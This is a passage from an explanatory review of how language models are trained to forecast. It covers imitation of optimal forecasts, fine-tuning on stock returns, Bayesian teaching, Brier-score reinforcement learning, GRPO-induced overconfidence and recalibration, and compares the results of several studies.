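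The spread of the forecasts also limits how closely the model can be following the latest value, because perceived persistence can't exceed the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the series. When true persistence is 0, the trained model's perceived persistence is at most about 0.20, compared with the 0.45 that Afrouzi and colleagues measured in people. When true persistence is 0.4, it is at most about 0.44, compared with 0.77 in people.

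The two-period forecasts remained poor. At a persistence of 0 they averaged 6.0, twice as far from the correct answer of 0 as before training, and their avoidable squared error was still 182.

These poor forecasts made b look better. If the two forecasts of a value are unrelated and persistence is 0, then

b = −V1 / (V1 + V2)

where V1 is the variance of the one-period forecasts and V2 that of the two-period forecasts. The trained model's figures give about −0.10, close to the −0.073 that Gao and colleagues report. If the two-period forecasts had been as good as the one-period ones, b would have been −0.50, worse than before training. The model did improve, but its insignificant b at this level is not the reason to think so.

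The spread after training rises with true persistence, so the model learned to estimate a series' persistence from the data. It didn't have to estimate the mean, because every training and test series had a mean of 0. The noise and the six persistence levels were also the same in both sets. Testing the model on series that vary around 100 would show whether it estimates the mean or has only learned to move its forecasts towards 0.

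### Training on actual stock returns

Nobody can calculate the best forecast of a stock return, so Gao and colleagues used the next month's actual return as the target. They trained Qwen3-32B separately on twelve-month histories of S&P 500 stocks from 2001 to 2011, then tested it on 51,724 monthly returns from 2016 to 2024. The table shows the effect of one extra percentage point of past return.

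| Month of the extra return | Forecast before training | Forecast after training | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | +0.39 points | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| One month earlier | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Two months earlier | +0.04 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Three months earlier | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The original model predicted that recent returns would continue, while the trained model predicted a larger reversal than occurred. The 95% interval for the actual effect of the latest month runs from about −0.10 to 0, so the trained model's weight of −0.12 is too strong for the test period. Reversals may have been stronger in the training years, which included the 2008 crash.

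Training also made the average forecast worse, raising it from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%, which compounds to about 41% a year. This may be because the most likely outcome differs from the average one. Training on actual returns teaches a model which answers are likely, and the researchers had it write the most likely token at each step. If 58% of months bring gains, a gain is always the more likely answer, so the model will forecast one almost every time. Calculated targets avoid this problem because each series has a single right answer.

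The slope from regressing actual returns on the forecasts, ideally 1, was −0.074 before training and 0.136 afterwards. When the trained model forecast a return one percentage point higher, the actual return was only about 0.14 points higher on average. Even this slope may overstate the model's skill, because the regression first subtracts each stock's average return over the whole test period, which no forecaster could have known in advance. When the researchers dropped this adjustment for their two prompt-based remedies, the slopes shrank by more than half and were no longer statistically significant. They don't report the same check for the trained model.

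A rough calculation from these slopes and spreads puts the original model's squared error about 29% above that of forecasting 1.1% for every stock every month, and the trained model's about 9% above. Training removed most of the excess error, but the plain average was still the better forecast.

### Learning from an ideal reasoner

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. In each of five rounds, the model acts as a booking assistant and recommends one of three flights, which differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. A simulated user then reveals which flight they prefer. The user's preferences stay the same in every round, so they are the fundamental that the model must infer from the choices.

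The program starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely. It then rules out those that conflict with the user's choices and recommends the flight that best fits the average of the rest. Its recommendations are right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

The researchers generated ten conversations for each simulated user, 6,240 in all, and fine-tuned three small models to reproduce the Bayesian program's recommendations. They trained other copies on the flights the users actually preferred. For each model, the table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds, first for the original, then for the copy trained on the users' preferred flights, and then for the copy trained on the program's recommendations.

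| Model | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37, 61, 76 | 37, 53, 66 | 54, 61, 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38, 62, 75 | 41, 56, 65 | 59, 63, 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37, 53, 68 | 36, 48, 59 | 43, 66, 69 |

The models learned more from the program's guesses, which were often wrong, than from the correct answers. In the early rounds, the correct answer often depends on preferences that the user has not yet revealed. A model trained on such answers must reproduce choices that the evidence can't explain, whereas the program's guesses always follow from the evidence. Training on calculated forecasts has the same advantage over training on actual returns.

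None of the models was trained on hotels or shopping, so the gains there are evidence that they learned more than facts about flights. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for further evidence in the Gemma models' internal activations. They could read estimates of the user's preferences from both trained copies, but the Bayesian-trained copy's estimates were closer to the program's. Transferring the Bayesian-trained copy's beliefs into the other copy improved the other copy's recommendations, though not to the Bayesian-trained copy's level. The Bayesian-trained model therefore seems to form beliefs and use them, at least in part.

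Its mistakes were also more reasonable. When it disagreed with the program, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. The copy trained on correct answers gave them 48% and 26%.

The experiment with real people shows a possible drawback of this training. The original models did well with human users after a single round, because they already expected people to prefer cheaper flights, but they did not improve in later rounds. The Bayesian program assumed that a taste for expensive flights was just as common. Models trained to imitate it improved from round to round, but they beat the originals in only some model families. They may have learned to use new evidence but lost a good base rate. Qiu and colleagues found that training on Bayesian programs with other starting assumptions worked about as well for simulated users, so a program with realistic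 base rates might avoid the problem.

### Rewarding forecasts once the outcome is known

Most real questions have no ideal reasoner to imitate, but they do eventually have outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own forecasts, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Suppose an event has a true probability of q. A forecast of p then has an expected Brier score of

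q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The final term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best forecast is p = q. The score therefore penalises both overreaction and underreaction, and the researcher doesn't need to know q.

Squaring the error is essential because if the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the best forecast for an event with a 24% chance of happening would be 0%.

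Training on mathematics and code usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains. With that reward, the best answer to a yes-or-no question is "no" whether the probability of "yes" is 24% or 1%, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its reward. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a model trained this way is likely to be overconfident. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding accuracy alone led to poor calibration.

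They also found a weakness in the Brier reward when the model has to supply the answer itself, such as the name of the next prime minister. Their version gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer with confidence c, and −c² for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, reported with 10% confidence, earns 0.01 on average, barely more than the 0 for reporting zero confidence in any answer. The model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the guess's expected reward to 0.11 without changing the best confidence to report. With this change, "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

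Training on a single outcome can still reward overreaction. When an event with a probability of 24% happens, a forecast of 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the correct forecast gets 0.58, where lower is better. Training favours the correct forecast only when scores are averaged over many questions. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 24% from one of 10% would take about 45 outcomes of similar events.

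### How a common training method creates overconfidence

Even with a Brier reward, the training method can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model makes several forecasts for the same question. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *AlphaBet* shows that the subtraction is harmless but the division changes which forecast training favours. In effect, the method divides each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs.

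Suppose the true probability is 20% and the model's forecasts are all close to 20%. A small change in the forecast affects the Brier score four times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, so the rewards are four times as spread out when it happens. Dividing each outcome's probability by the relative spread of its rewards gives 20/4 = 5 for the event happening and 80/1 = 80 for it not happening, so training favours a forecast of 5/85, or 5.9%. At 5.9%, the ratio of the spreads is 16, and the favoured forecast falls to 1.5%. The model drifts towards 0% even though its forecast of 20% was correct.

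*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of overconfidence in practice. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Leaving out the division reduced the share to 7.9%, though some answers then contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. *AlphaBet* reports that the division worsened Brier scores but hardly affected how often the model's top answer was right, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

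### What outcome training has achieved

Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. The prompts for the market questions included news headlines from before the forecast date. They trained it on each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes made it memorize the outcomes. The table gives results for 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

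| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. Some of this gain may have come from averaging seven forecasts, which cancels random errors without any training.

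Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* compares a model, before and after training, with a forecast based only on the base rate. In the previous tournament, 18.8% of similar questions had resolved "yes", and forecasting 18.8% for every question scored 22.3 (higher is better). The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 38.6 before training and 45.8 afterwards, level with the best general models.

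*AlphaBet* trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, to search for news and forecast events. The training used 1,028 events, and the model forecast most of them on several dates. Training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they are higher than ordinary Brier scores. The crowd still did better on the first benchmark, where the original model typically gave the actual outcome a probability 52% lower than the crowd did. After training, the model's probability was typically 33% lower than the crowd's.

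The researchers gave the same articles to different models to find out what the trained model had learned. It scored about 0.06 better than the original. The articles the trained model had found improved the scores of every model tested by a further 0.011 to 0.016.

More than half of the 0.06 gain also appeared when the models received no articles. Without articles, the original model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 that comes from giving every answer the same probability, and the trained model scored 0.765. The trained model had mostly learned not to be confident without evidence. The remaining gain of about 0.024 is the best available estimate of how much better it became at using news.

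Training the model to forecast each event on several dates also helped. It scored 0.626, while a version trained on only one date per event scored a worse 0.668. The advantage was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next did not improve its forecasts.

### Data, noise and transfer

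The three methods differ in how much the researcher must know in advance and how much noise the model must learn from.

| | Best forecast | Ideal reasoner | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher needs | The rule behind each series | A complete model of the task | Resolved questions and dated news |
| Examples used | About 30,000 | 6,240 | 1,028 events to 110,000 questions |
| Noise in the target | None for simulated series, very large for returns | None, given the evidence | Large |
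| Tests beyond the training data | New series of the same kind | Hotels, shopping and real people | Later events and, in one study, general exams |

Stock returns are so noisy that even the 51,724 in the stock test were not enough to establish whether the weight on the latest month should be −0.10 or 0. A model trained on a similar amount of such data can't learn the right weight precisely, however well the training works.

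Outcome rewards have the advantage of using real questions, but these need careful preparation. Chandak and colleagues had language models write about 745,000 questions from news articles and kept 52,183. At one stage, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. Training on the unfiltered questions made forecasts worse. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, also reports this result.

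Only part of what their 8-billion-parameter model learned transferred to other tasks. Its calibration improved on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which required no forecasting. But in a separate experiment, training only on questions with free-form answers did not improve yes-or-no forecasts. According to *OpenForecaster*, a post about the model, the logical consistency of its long-range forecasts improved on one check and worsened on another. The first check, which is close to the martingale property, compares a forecast with the average of what it would become under each answer to a second question. Violations fell by 18% to 19% on this check, but violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% rose by 37% to 46%.

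### When the fundamental itself has changed

A model trained to forecast movement towards a stable mean may be slow to adjust when that mean changes. Take a series with a persistence of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 20. Repeating the latest value adds about 171 to the average squared error, while moving the right distance towards the mean adds nothing as long as the mean stays the same. If the mean rises by 50 and the forecaster keeps using the old one, every forecast is 30 too low, which adds 900. Repeating the latest value would therefore give a lower average squared error if more than about 19% of forecasts were made while the forecaster was still using the old mean.

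The simulated series that Gao and colleagues used had no such changes, so their model had no examples from which to learn to detect them. The simulated travellers never changed their preferences either. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that changing the order of the evidence did not significantly affect the Bayesian-trained model's accuracy. That is right for fixed preferences, but if a traveller's tastes change in the fourth round, the latest choices should count for more.

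The exact program would do even worse, because it permanently rules out any preferences that conflict with even one choice. Real people sometimes made choices that contradicted their stated preferences, and the Bayesian-trained models were more accurate for these people than the program they had imitated. A better teacher would allow for mistakes and changes, and training examples could include both. Researchers can calculate the best forecast even for a simulated series whose mean occasionally jumps, but none of these studies trained a model on such series.

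Training on outcomes includes real changes, but only those that happened in the training period. *AlphaBet* trained on events up to February 2026 and tested on March to May, so its results don't show how the model would perform after a larger change. A model can also learn the base rate of one set of questions and apply it to another. If the learned rate of "yes" outcomes is 18.8% and the true rate is 33%, this adds about 0.02 to the model's average Brier score. Chandak and colleagues trained their model on articles published up to a month before each outcome, so it wasn't trained to use news from the final month, when a forecast may need to change most.

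### Statistical tools and recalibration

Training a language model may be unnecessary for numerical series. Xu and colleagues describe classical statistical models as strong baselines that take little compute, although they can't use news or policy announcements. A system could use a regression to weigh the latest value against the mean, and use the language model only for facts that aren't in the numbers.

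Qiu and colleagues tested a similar division of labour, in which the untrained models estimated the user's preferences and a program chose the flight that best matched those estimates. Accuracy rose from 37% to 48% for Gemma and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but fell from 37% to 34% for Qwen. When they gave Gemma the preferences that the Bayesian program had inferred, the accuracy of its own recommendations hardly improved (38%). The flight-choosing program reached 62% using the estimates Gemma then gave, so Gemma evidently had useful information that it failed to apply in its own recommendations.

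When models forecast events, a better procedure can also provide some of the benefit of training. *AlphaBet* compared its trained model with BLF, a procedure in which the untrained model keeps an explicit record of its beliefs as it searches. BLF achieved 57% of the trained model's improvement in Brier score on the first benchmark and 24% on the second.

*Recalibration* corrects forecasts after the model has made them. The researcher fits a formula relating past forecasts to their outcomes, then applies it to new forecasts. For the stock model, the formula would multiply each forecast's distance from the average forecast by 0.136 and lower that average from 2.9% to 1.1%. By the same rough calculation as before, this would change the model's squared error from 9% worse than the plain average's to 0.1% better.

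A common formula for recalibrating probabilities multiplies the log odds by a constant. If events that a model rates at 80% happen 65% of the time, the constant is 0.45, and a forecast of 90% becomes 73%. Turtel and colleagues' original model had a calibration error of 0.089. If its forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by this much at every level of probability, perfect recalibration would improve the Brier score by 0.089², or 0.008, about a third of what training achieved. If the difference varied, recalibration could improve the score by more.

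A single formula can correct the average mistake but can't give each case its own weight. Suppose a model always repeats the latest value, and half of its series have a persistence of 0 and half 0.8. If a formula multiplies every forecast by 0.4, a forecast of 50 becomes 20, although the right answer is 0 for the first half and 40 for the second. Recalibrating event forecasts has the same limit, because it changes an 80% forecast by the same amount whether the forecast rests on a long record or on this morning's headlines.
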